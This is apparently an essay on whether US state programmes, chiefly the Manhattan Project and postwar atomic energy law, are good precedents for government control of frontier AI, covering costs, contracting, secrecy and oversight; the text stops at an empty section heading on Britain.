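# State Programmes in Nuclear Weapons, Satellite Reconnaissance, Cryptology and GPS as Precedents for a Frontier AI Programme

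## Why these four programmes come up in the debate over frontier AI

The United States government created, or for decades dominated, four strategically important technologies: nuclear weapons, reconnaissance satellites, cryptology (the making and breaking of codes) and the satellite navigation system GPS. These were state programmes, meaning that officials set the goals, public money covered most of the cost and the state controlled the results, although companies and universities did much of the work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Private companies do that work and mostly finance it. People who want the government to take charge of frontier AI cite the older programmes as precedents, and so do people who only expect or fear such a takeover.

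### Buchanan's claim

Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)* recounts an interview in which Ben Buchanan, former special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, told the journalist Ezra Klein that modern AI developed without the deep Defense Department funding and involvement that every other revolutionary technology of the last century had from the start. The examples given are the internet, the microprocessor, GPS and space technology.

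In a late 2025 podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan put it more loosely. He said AI is "probably the first one since the railroad" to come almost exclusively from the private sector. With nuclear weapons and space, he said, companies may have done the work, "but the government's cutting the check."

The qualifier "almost exclusively" matters because the Institute's account, in which today's AI systems are developing with "zero government involvement", is too strong. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made much the same argument as Buchanan, but added that the Defense Department and other agencies funded a large share of AI work in the 20th century. He credited the private sector with much of the last decade's progress. So the claim is true of the recent large models but not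 of the field as a whole. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that officials like to answer him by recalling the AI research they funded in the 1980s. He said this misses the point, because what matters now is how quickly an agency can start using a company's newly released model.

Sullivan said that public research, funding and procurement gave the government "an early and critical role in shaping developments". An agency that pays for research reads the progress reports and needs staff who can judge them. It can also change the specification or stop the money. Funding therefore gives the government an understanding of a technology, usually well before the public has any, and influence over the people who build it. A government that first encounters a model when a company offers it for sale has to obtain both through testing agreements, purchases or law. The Institute's account describes such a government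 as lacking a real say and trying to catch up.

Sullivan saw benefits in this as well as drawbacks. Taxpayers don't pay the full cost of training the models, and American companies lead the world. But he worried that the same companies now make decisions with large consequences for national security.

Cryptology appears on neither of Buchanan's lists, but it belongs with the other three because it shows what can happen after a state has long dominated a field. Academics and companies began to do serious cryptologic work of their own in public.

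### From observation to policy

Buchanan was describing a difference, but others have treated the older programmes as something to repeat, or at least as a forecast. In *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He used the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, as his guide to how it would come about.

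In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that legislators "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The recommendation appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the Commission's annual report. The chapter defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains" and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that the proposal was the top one of the Commission's 32 recommendations.

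The proposal included two concrete steps. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and matching funding to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the higher of two ratings in a system that lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

The proposal resembles the Manhattan Project in its money, speed and priority access to materials. But the recommendation leaves open who would run the programme, who would own the resulting AGI, and what would be secret, and the answers to those questions were what made the original distinctive. The text could describe either a crash programme under military command or a very large purchasing budget. The recommendation is also in some tension with the rest of the chapter, where the Commission counts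 the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation among China's handicaps and finds that the United States, with its private companies, already leads in AI models.

A year later, the president made the comparison in Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (*Federal Register*, 2025). The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" to apply AI to scientific research under the Department of Energy. The comparison is one of urgency, ambition and origins, since the order traces the department and its laboratories back to the wartime project.

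Buchanan draws a different lesson. He told ChinaTalk that he would push the military and the intelligence agencies to use what the companies have built with the boldness of CORONA, the early spy-satellite programme that dropped canisters of film from space. He also asked who would be the "Rickover of this era", after Hyman Rickover, the admiral who brought nuclear propulsion into the US Navy. In this view, the companies keep building the models and the state has to become good at adopting them. In a Foreign Affairs essay, he and Tantum Collins call for a new "grand bargain" between the technology industry and the government.

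So four texts that invoke the same history recommend or predict quite different things, and some specialists think that history is a poor guide. Vivek Chilukuri (2024), of the Center for a New American Security, objects that frontier AI resembles neither the Manhattan Project, where a few government laboratories drove the research, nor the defence industry, where the government is the ultimate client of a few large firms. In his view, AI companies lead the research, govern themselves, and sell mostly to other companies and to foreign governments. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

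### What an analogy can do

Chilukuri's objection is strongest against using an analogy to copy an institution from one field into another. Sophia Hatz (2025) argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that scholars mostly use the nuclear analogy for other purposes. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that focus on AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or regulation. She excluded those that engaged too little with any nuclear case or made no recommendation for AI. The remaining forty-three works deal with the early years of a transformative technology, security between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

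Hatz finds that these works often concede the differences. AI is software, it changes fast, private industry leads it, outsiders can hardly verify what a developer is doing, and governments do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. She then identifies functions that the analogy still serves despite these differences.

Nuclear history comes up partly because it supplies concepts for the AI debate. Under the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which holds that states whose AI infrastructure is open to attack might deter one another from racing alone to superintelligence. People can find the concept useful without believing that data centres are like missiles, because applying it requires them to ask what each side could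 threaten and how credibly.

The analogy also offers warnings. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security of that standard would leave rival AI teams close behind. A developer that relied on secrecy to protect its lead and left safety work until the last moment would therefore have very little time for it. A nuclear policy that worked may also not work for AI if the reason for its success is missing. For example, inspectors can look for uranium, but software is harder to inspect.

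Finally, history widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. After 1945, American officials seriously proposed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The plan failed, but Hatz reports that later writers cite it to persuade people to consider equally radical ideas about AI, such as an international monopoly over computing resources.

This should only partly reassure anyone who distrusts the comparison. Hatz selected works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so her sample leans towards people who expected to find a lesson there. She shows that the analogy can be useful without a close similarity, but she does not test whether those uses led to better policy, and widening the range of options can just as easily bring a bad one into consideration. Hatz also repeats some cautions from the works themselves: nobody can rerun history with one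 factor changed, a single case is a sample of one, and the surviving record may be biased. Adding satellite reconnaissance, cryptology and GPS to nuclear weapons helps with the small sample, but less than four separate cases would, because one government ran all four programmes and the Cold War shaped each of them.

### Models, contracts and secrets

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a set of instructions for calculating with them. Training sets the weights. The computer makes predictions on example data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model and can run it, given enough chips, without paying for the training. This is why Aschenbrenner calls stolen weights "literally a copy of superintelligence".

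Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and it requires specialised chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. Buchanan says he became convinced of compute's decisive importance between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Several papers in Hatz's review treat chips as the counterpart of uranium, a physical input that a government could track and ration. But Hatz also notes that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect, and that nothing in the nuclear world quite corresponds to the release of trained weights.

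The contracting terms describe ways a state can get something built without building it itself. A programme office is a small government staff with its own budget and the authority to direct contractors. It chooses the firms, sets the requirements, approves changes and is responsible for the schedule. In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant or laboratory, the state owns the site and a company or university runs it, supplying managers and skilled workers. If the operator leaves, the government keeps the plant and everything in it.

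A cost-plus contract puts the risk of unpredictable costs on the government, which reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays a fee on top. If a plant estimated at $100 million ends up costing $160 million, the government covers the extra $60 million, provided it accepts the expenses as legitimate, whereas under a fixed-price contract the builder would absorb it. Firms will take on very uncertain work on these terms, but they have less reason to be thrifty, so the government needs people who can check the bills and understand the engineering.

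Classification means marking information as secret for national security reasons. Only people with a security clearance may see classified information, and only if they need it for their work. Compartmentation applies the second condition much more strictly, giving each worker only the secrets that their own task requires. A machinist may know the exact dimensions of a part without knowing what it is for. Compartmentation limits what a spy in one compartment can learn about the rest, but it limits honest workers too, so there may be nobody placed to notice an error that spans two compartments. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz's review covers, make a related point about AI policy, that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate.

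### Who directed, who paid, who kept what from whom

Three questions help to separate the parts of these histories that bear on AI from the parts that merely sound like it.

Directing a programme means choosing its goal and technical route, and being able to halt it. A state can direct a programme while private companies carry out almost all of the work, as Buchanan's remark about the check implies. The use of contractors is therefore weak evidence of how closely a programme resembles frontier AI. It is more informative to ask whether a contractor could have pursued a different goal when the government objected.

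How much control a government gets depends partly on its share of the cost, the form of the contract and whether the supplier has other buyers. A firm whose only customer is the government has to accept its terms or leave the business. The AI companies Chilukuri describes have plenty of other customers. Public money on the scale the Review Commission had in mind might therefore buy a great deal of AI without the kind of control that came with paying for nearly everything.

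A government may keep a technology secret from an enemy, an ally, its own legislature, the public, or the people building it, and success with one of these groups is little evidence of success with the others. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though, as Aschenbrenner points out, the vice-president of the United States did not know it existed.

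## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

In 1939 and 1940, before the American bomb effort became a state programme, academic physicists did most of the work on uranium in university laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it. The government took over gradually. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's short official history, concludes that no single decision created the project.

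### From the first warning to the Army

At the end of 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei broke in two when neutrons struck them. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and frees more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had taken refuge in the United States, feared a German bomb and helped Albert Einstein write a warning to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented it in October. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, which met that month, and government spending began in February 1940 with $6,000.

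In June 1940 the science administrator Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee, which absorbed the Uranium Committee. Bush stopped further publication on uranium. He barred foreign-born scientists from the committee on security grounds, although refugees had first raised the alarm. A year later he obtained a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and reported directly to the president.

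After two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences, in May and July 1941, Bush still had no evidence that a bomb could be ready in time to matter. The main obstacle was the material. Slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a light form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so purifying it meant sorting atoms by a tiny difference in weight. Nobody in America could say how much a bomb would need, or whether the reaction would run fast enough to explode.

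A British committee codenamed MAUD had been working on those questions, and a draft of its report reached Bush in July 1941. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of sufficiently pure uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Gosling treats this as the turning point. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. The president told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but kept the decision on production for himself. An American review in November estimated that a bomb would need between two and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt returned Bush's report in January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and advised him to keep it in his own safe.

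By then the United States was at war. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a copy of the government's August 1945 account, records that in December 1941 Bush expected to spend four or five million dollars on pilot plants and thought the Army should take over when full-scale construction began. The Army arrived earlier, before there were any pilot plants to learn from. In the summer of 1942 its Corps of Engineers took charge of process development, purchasing, engineering and sites, along with about 60 per cent of the proposed 1943 budget. The Corps names its districts after places, and this one had its first office in New York, so it became the Manhattan Engineer District.

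The first commander, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. On 17 September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer officer in charge of building the Pentagon, in command of the whole project. Within two days Groves had moved to obtain the site and secured a higher priority rating for materials.

A priority rating, like the DX rating that the Review Commission wanted for AI supplies, can't increase the total supply of a good. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets of one plant. Electronic tubes, generators and regulators were also in short supply for much of 1943.

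Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that by 1942, unlike ten years earlier, the scientific route was clear enough for massive funding to speed up the project. They are right about the physics, but the engineering was still uncertain, and most of the money was spent finding out what would work.

### Command and contractors

A Top Policy Group under Roosevelt consisted of Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and Bush's colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard. A Military Policy Committee, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and OSRD, supervised Groves. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, ran the district from Tennessee. According to the Department of Energy's historians, OSRD's role effectively ended in May 1943. Scientists had started the effort but now played a supporting part in a construction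 project.

Groves used his authority mostly to force decisions. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago physicists a week to choose a reactor design and told them that a wrong decision was better than none. In January 1943 he demanded that the first section of a plant be running by 1 July, even though the design of the plant's equipment was still changing.

Groves's organisation bought land, let contracts and built towns, but it did not manufacture uranium or plutonium. For plutonium, a man-made element that also undergoes fission, he turned to the chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the production complex at Hanford in Washington State. DuPont was reluctant because it still resented charges that it had profiteered in the First World War. It therefore took its costs plus one dollar, promised to leave the bomb business after the war and offered all patents to the government.

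This was a cost-plus contract without the usual profit. The company demanded full charge of the plutonium work at the Tennessee site. Before accepting the job, it told Groves that mass production by 1945 was unlikely. The Chicago scientists complained that they were becoming a subsidiary of the company.

Some scientists complained about DuPont's caution, which later saved the first Hanford reactor. The reactor started up in September 1944, ran for a few hours and shut down. A form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing too many neutrons for the chain reaction to continue. DuPont's engineers had insisted on many spare fuel tubes over the scientists' objections, and the operators loaded these to raise the power enough to overcome the effect.

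The Tennessee site, Oak Ridge, had several operators. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, and Tennessee Eastman ran it with equipment from Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers. Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25. Both plants were government-owned and contractor-operated, and the companies had no other lawful customer for their output. None could have pursued a different goal against the government's wishes.

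The University of California held the contract to provide staff and supplies for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and built the bombs. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the science, and the Army ran the post and its security. Groves had wanted the scientists in uniform, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists Oppenheimer wanted to recruit, thought a military chain of command unsuited to research. Groves and Conant then promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and it never became military. Scientists whom Groves could not replace had some bargaining power even under wartime command, though only over how they worked.

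### Rival routes to the same material

Several methods could produce the explosive material. The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas passes repeatedly through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more easily each time. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules collect at the outside. A fourth method uses a reactor, then called a pile, to turn some of the plentiful uranium-238 into plutonium. Chemists can extract the plutonium because it is a different element, so this method does not require separating uranium atoms from one another.

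In May 1942 Bush's advisers could not tell which of four methods of producing fissile material would work best, so they recommended all four. By November engineers at Westinghouse had failed to stop the centrifuge's vibrations from breaking its parts, and Groves dropped it. The other three methods went straight to full scale. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, one day after Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction. Roosevelt approved the whole plan on 28 December.

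Skipping the pilot plants caused problems. The first part of Y-12 leaked, shorted out and slid out of alignment, and in December 1943 Groves shut it down and sent its magnet coils back to the manufacturer. K-25, which was half a mile long, was being built without a usable barrier to put in it. In April 1944 Oppenheimer drew Groves's attention to another process, liquid thermal diffusion, which the Navy had developed separately. The Navy's plant had 100 columns, and Groves gave a contractor ninety days to bring one with 2,142 into operation.

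The Manhattan Project combined three processes to enrich uranium. The S-50 thermal plant and K-25 each enriched it a little, and Y-12 took their output and completed the enrichment. The government had funded rival methods in case some failed, but ended up using them as consecutive stages, on a feed schedule that Nichols coordinated.

Something similar happened with the weapon. The designers had planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. They abandoned this in July 1944 because reactor-made plutonium contained an impurity that would set off the reaction too soon. Using any of Hanford's plutonium in a bomb then depended on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Implosion had been a low priority at Los Alamos until late 1943.

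### Where the money went

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, sets out the spending to the end of 1945.

| Item | Millions of 1945 dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all plants and services | 1,188 | 63% |
| – K-25, gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% |
| – Y-12, electromagnetic | 478 | 25% |
| – S-50, thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
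| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| **Total** | **1,890** | |

The three uranium plants together cost about a billion dollars, more than half of the project's total cost. Each of the two large ones, Y-12 and K-25, cost more than Hanford. The heavy water plants were built only in case graphite failed in the reactors, and the project made little use of them. The first uranium bomb needed Y-12, and Y-12 needed more enriched feed than it could make for itself, so neither of the large uranium plants was wasted.

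Los Alamos, which dominates popular accounts, received 4 per cent of the project's spending. Nearly three-quarters of the total went on plant rather than operations, and Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945, saying that scientists were necessary to build the bomb but could not have built it alone.

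*The New World*, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, is the first volume of the Atomic Energy Commission's official history and covers the project's spending to the end of 1946. Its monthly figures, which Groves's biographer Stan Norris copied out under one of Wellerstein's articles, total $2.19 billion. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. By the end of that year the government had spent $1.3 billion, and Los Alamos had not yet received any plutonium from Hanford. The President and the Bomb, a reference site on nuclear history, cautions that Hewlett wrote from classified files and that Commission officials could alter his text, and it treats his volumes as a first draft of the history.

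Early estimates of the project's cost were much lower than the final figure. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By December 1942, when Bush asked Roosevelt for full-scale plants, his estimate had reached $400 million according to Wellerstein, or $500 million according to Gosling. The project eventually cost four or five times that much.

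Stine puts the project's total cost at $22 billion in 2008 prices over five years, compared with $98 billion over fourteen years for the Apollo moon programme. In their most expensive years, the Manhattan Project accounted for 1 per cent of federal spending and Apollo for 2.2 per cent, though the Manhattan Project's share was lower partly because total wartime spending was so high. Stine was writing for legislators considering a crash programme in energy research, and she warned them that both projects had advantages energy lacked. Each had one concrete goal, and the government was going to use the result, so it didn't have to succeed commercially.

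### Half a million workers

The usual figure for the workforce is about 125,000. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) traces it to a postwar personnel report that counts 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. That is the number employed at one time, whereas the same report shows about 610,000 hirings by the end of 1946. Assuming that the project replaced roughly 17 per cent of its workers each month, Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 of these hirings came before the end of the war. The estimate is rough and counts anyone hired twice as two people.

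The difference comes from turnover. In an average month, a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left, with three resigning for every one dismissed. Those who resigned did so because of illness, family trouble, other jobs and bad conditions, and only 2 per cent of them complained about pay. On Wellerstein's chart, Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand people. The secrecy system therefore had to cover a small group who knew what they were making and hundreds of thousands who passed through the sites without knowing.

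### Keeping Congress out

Hiding the money also required keeping most of Congress uninformed. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes Bush's December 1942 warning to Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money therefore came from the president's discretionary funds. Once the Army began building, it drew on War Department appropriations whose headings did not reveal the bomb project.

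Spending at this rate attracted attention anyway. Senator Harry Truman and several others asked questions. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House unless officials let him in on the secret, then relented. According to Stine, who draws on Groves's memoir, Stimson discouraged inquiring members of Congress from asking more or visiting the sites.

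In February 1944, when the project had been under construction for more than a year, congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls a "blank check". She reports, again following Groves, that they still knew nothing about the project. Wellerstein says that officials eventually told a small group of politicians the secret so that they could approve further requests and keep their colleagues quiet. The accounts conflict on how much the leaders knew, but in both, a handful of legislators approved the money without the staff, hearings or technical advice that would have let them judge the project.

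Truman heard the full story from Stimson on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after becoming president. Aschenbrenner's remark that the vice-president did not know of the project is true of Truman, who had held that office since January, but not of his predecessor, Wallace, who had sat on the Top Policy Group from the start.

Gosling calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise, because as long as Groves had White House support, he got the money he needed and could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Wellerstein emphasises that the same arrangement let the project quintuple its budget without anyone outside having to agree. Both descriptions are accurate. Groves was free to pay for three unproven processes at once, and he could have kept paying for them even if all three were failing. The project's success is weak evidence for the method, since even insiders could not say in the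 summer of 1944 whether it would succeed. At that point Y-12 was faltering, K-25 had no barriers, and the plutonium gun had been abandoned.

### Codes, compartments and spies

The project used code words and uninformative names to keep its work secret. The Nuclear Museum describes a code in which plutonium was "copper" and uranium-235 was "magnesium". The reactor group in Chicago was called the Metallurgical Laboratory, and the name Y-12 was meaningless. OSRD signed some later contracts to conceal the Manhattan District's interest in a subject. Press censorship discouraged newspapers from drawing attention to the work. At the sites, guards controlled the gates and even children wore identity badges.

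Compartmentation kept many employees from knowing what they were making until they heard it on the radio after Hiroshima. Women just out of high school in Tennessee watched the dials at Y-12 without knowing what the machines separated. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* quotes the reply Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, got when he asked at his job interview what he would be doing: "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!"

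Secrecy also slowed the work. Los Alamos bought its supplies through a system that concealed the laboratory, and the delays were a constant irritation. Secrecy was also part of the reason for a more serious delay, the project's late adoption of the Navy's thermal process for enriching uranium. Roosevelt had ordered that the bomb be an Army programme and that the Navy stay out of its deliberations, and Groves was not up to date on the Navy's research when Oppenheimer wrote to him in 1944. But Bush had known of that research since 1942 and had judged it too slow to help.

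Oppenheimer argued from the beginning that the bomb laboratory should be physically isolated but allow its scientists to talk freely with one another, and Groves agreed. This free discussion made Los Alamos a better laboratory, but it also meant that the project's internal restrictions on sharing information were loosest where the most valuable secrets were.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed nuclear information to the Soviet Union from 1942 to 1949. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed secrets from the laboratory. The security forces tapped telephones and read mail, but Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they did not catch a single spy there, and that for about five years nobody in public life knew there had been any. Compartmentation could not stop Fuchs because he needed the secrets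 for his job.

The project hid the bomb from Germany and Japan, but Wellerstein doubts that the security system deserves much credit, because the Axis powers had almost no working intelligence service inside the United States and missed several prominent leaks. The Soviet Union, then an American ally, made a serious effort to spy on the project and obtained the secret.

In June 1945 executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide met a government committee, which came away more convinced that the American lead in production plants was three to ten years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and near the bottom of that range. The interval alone does not show how much time the spies saved. Stolen designs helped Soviet scientists avoid some dead ends, but their government still had to build the factories, and Wellerstein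 has seen estimates of about 600,000 people for that effort, similar to the American total.

### The scientists who objected

In 1944 Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had helped explain fission, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, hoping to prevent an arms race. The two leaders rejected the idea that September and agreed to have inquiries made about Bohr in case he was leaking information.

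Most scientists had no such access. They had joined because they feared a German bomb, a fear that proved mistaken. By August 1944 Groves and General Marshall recognised that Germany might surrender first and that Japan would then be the target. Wellerstein describes how, as the work advanced, the bomb went from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for use against Japan, almost without debate. Fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy on the bomb.

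In May 1945 Stimson appointed an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb's use and on postwar policy. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago work, served as its scientific panel. On 31 May the committee concluded that the United States should drop the bomb without warning on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Compton briefed his Chicago staff on 2 June. A group there led by the physicist James Franck, and including Szilard, then wrote the Franck Report, which argued that using the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it in an uninhabited place would make an arms race inevitable, and that only international control could stop one.

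Stimson gave Truman the committee's recommendation on 6 June, and the report is dated 11 June, so its arguments opposed advice the president already had. The report went to the scientific panel, whose four members disagreed with it. The Chicago scientists could not take their case to Congress or the newspapers without exposing the project.

Secrecy was only part of the reason they lost. Over lunch on 31 May the committee had discussed Lawrence's suggestion of a demonstration and raised objections that might well have come up in a public debate too. The bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and the shock of surprise would be gone. But the committee had considered this central idea only for part of a lunch and without the scientists who had thought hardest about the arms race, though it gave the manufacturers a hearing the next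 day.

The same small circle also planned for peacetime. Wellerstein judges that the United States came out of the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy at home or abroad, and with the false beliefs that there was a single atomic "secret" and that an American monopoly could last. Groves's organisation spent another $281 million in 1946 while workers left and Congress argued about who should control atomic energy. At the start of 1947 the organisation handed its plants, laboratories and secrets to a new civilian commission.

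## Government control of atomic energy in peacetime

From 1947 the United States government held a legal monopoly over atomic energy, which also had civilian uses. Private companies could mine uranium and run plants under contract, but they could not own a production plant or its output. Congress loosened these rules in 1954, when companies wanted to build power stations, but kept most of the secrecy.

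### Military or civilian control

The War Department produced the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of nuclear secrecy rules, an Army general and a lawyer for the department wrote it, working largely from a draft by Bush and Conant. Groves, Bush and Conant told the House of Representatives that only government control, through a commission with sweeping powers, could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Gosling records that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. But many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge objected to the military's role and, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, wanted to exchange research freely again now that the war was over. Truman later withdrew his support for the bill.

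In December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute bill, which was meant to leave the results of basic research free and restrict only the related techniques. Groves thought its security provisions were weak and its military presence too small. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners serve full time, because he expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people.

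The scientists won the argument over who would run atomic energy but largely lost the one over secrecy. One witness told the senators that basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". In early 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. The law Truman signed on 1 August put a civilian agency in charge and controlled information about as strictly as the Army had.

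Civilian control kept most of the bombs out of military hands only temporarily. According to *The President and the Bomb*, the civilian commission held almost the entire stockpile under Truman because officials feared that the armed forces might use weapons prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly all the weapons, though it still needed presidential authority to use them. The law permitted both arrangements because the president could order the commission to hand weapons over.

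### Ownership, licences and patents

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A committee of Army and Navy representatives could appeal against the commission's decisions to the service secretaries and, through them, to the president.

All fissile material in the country became the commission's property, and the government had to compensate the previous owners. Nobody else could own a plant able to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Unauthorised production carried up to five years in prison, or death if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but selling or moving any significant amount after it was mined required a licence. The commission could supply researchers and doctors with fissile material in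 quantities too small for a weapon, but it still owned the material.

The Act effectively prohibited private nuclear power stations, because it ruled out licences for activities that produced fissile material, and a uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs. A company could apply for a licence for other commercial uses of atomic energy. The commission first had to report on the proposed kind of use, and Congress then had ninety days of session to consider it. The commission could sell utilities any useful energy that its own production plants gave off.

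The Act revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material, compensated their owners, and allowed no new ones. Inventors in these fields had to send the commission a full description within sixty days, unless they filed a patent application in that time. For civilian inventions, the commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" and let its licensees use the invention for a reasonable royalty. The owner could not ask a court to stop them, and so could not use the patent to dominate the industry.

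### Contractors and the joint committee

The commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories and contracts, and the Act let it continue the wartime arrangement of government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plants. Contractors had to accept frequent inspections, follow the commission's security rules and get permission before subcontracting. They could leave if they disliked the terms, but could not lawfully build rival plants. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate each worker's "character, associations, and loyalty" before that worker could see secret data. Each year, the president set the amount of fissile material to produce, and the commission needed his consent to make bombs.

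During the war, a handful of legislators had approved money for a project they barely understood. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced this arrangement with a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it. The committee could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire its own experts. This was much stronger oversight than Groves had faced, although it concentrated knowledge in eighteen legislators. Congress could also vote money that the commission had to account for only by its own certificate.

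### Restricted Data

The Act defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data the commission decided it could safely publish.

Ordinary classified information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, which is why specialists call it "born classified". It can originate outside the government, so a physicist working alone might make a discovery and then have no right to keep the notes. The law forbade passing the result to anyone who lacked clearance, though it did not forbid the thinking that led to it.

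This rule caused little conflict at first because almost all American work on atomic energy took place in government facilities. It would restrict a field such as frontier AI much more, because companies produce most of the new knowledge there. Even in the nuclear field, conflicts arose when people outside the commission did relevant work. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, for which it had earlier granted them permits, and all four complied.

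Officials later relaxed the rule. Researchers may work openly on some new ways of separating uranium until a method shows a reasonable chance of producing useful quantities. Under regulations issued in 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The secretary first used this power in 2001, for a laser process.

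### Cutting off Britain

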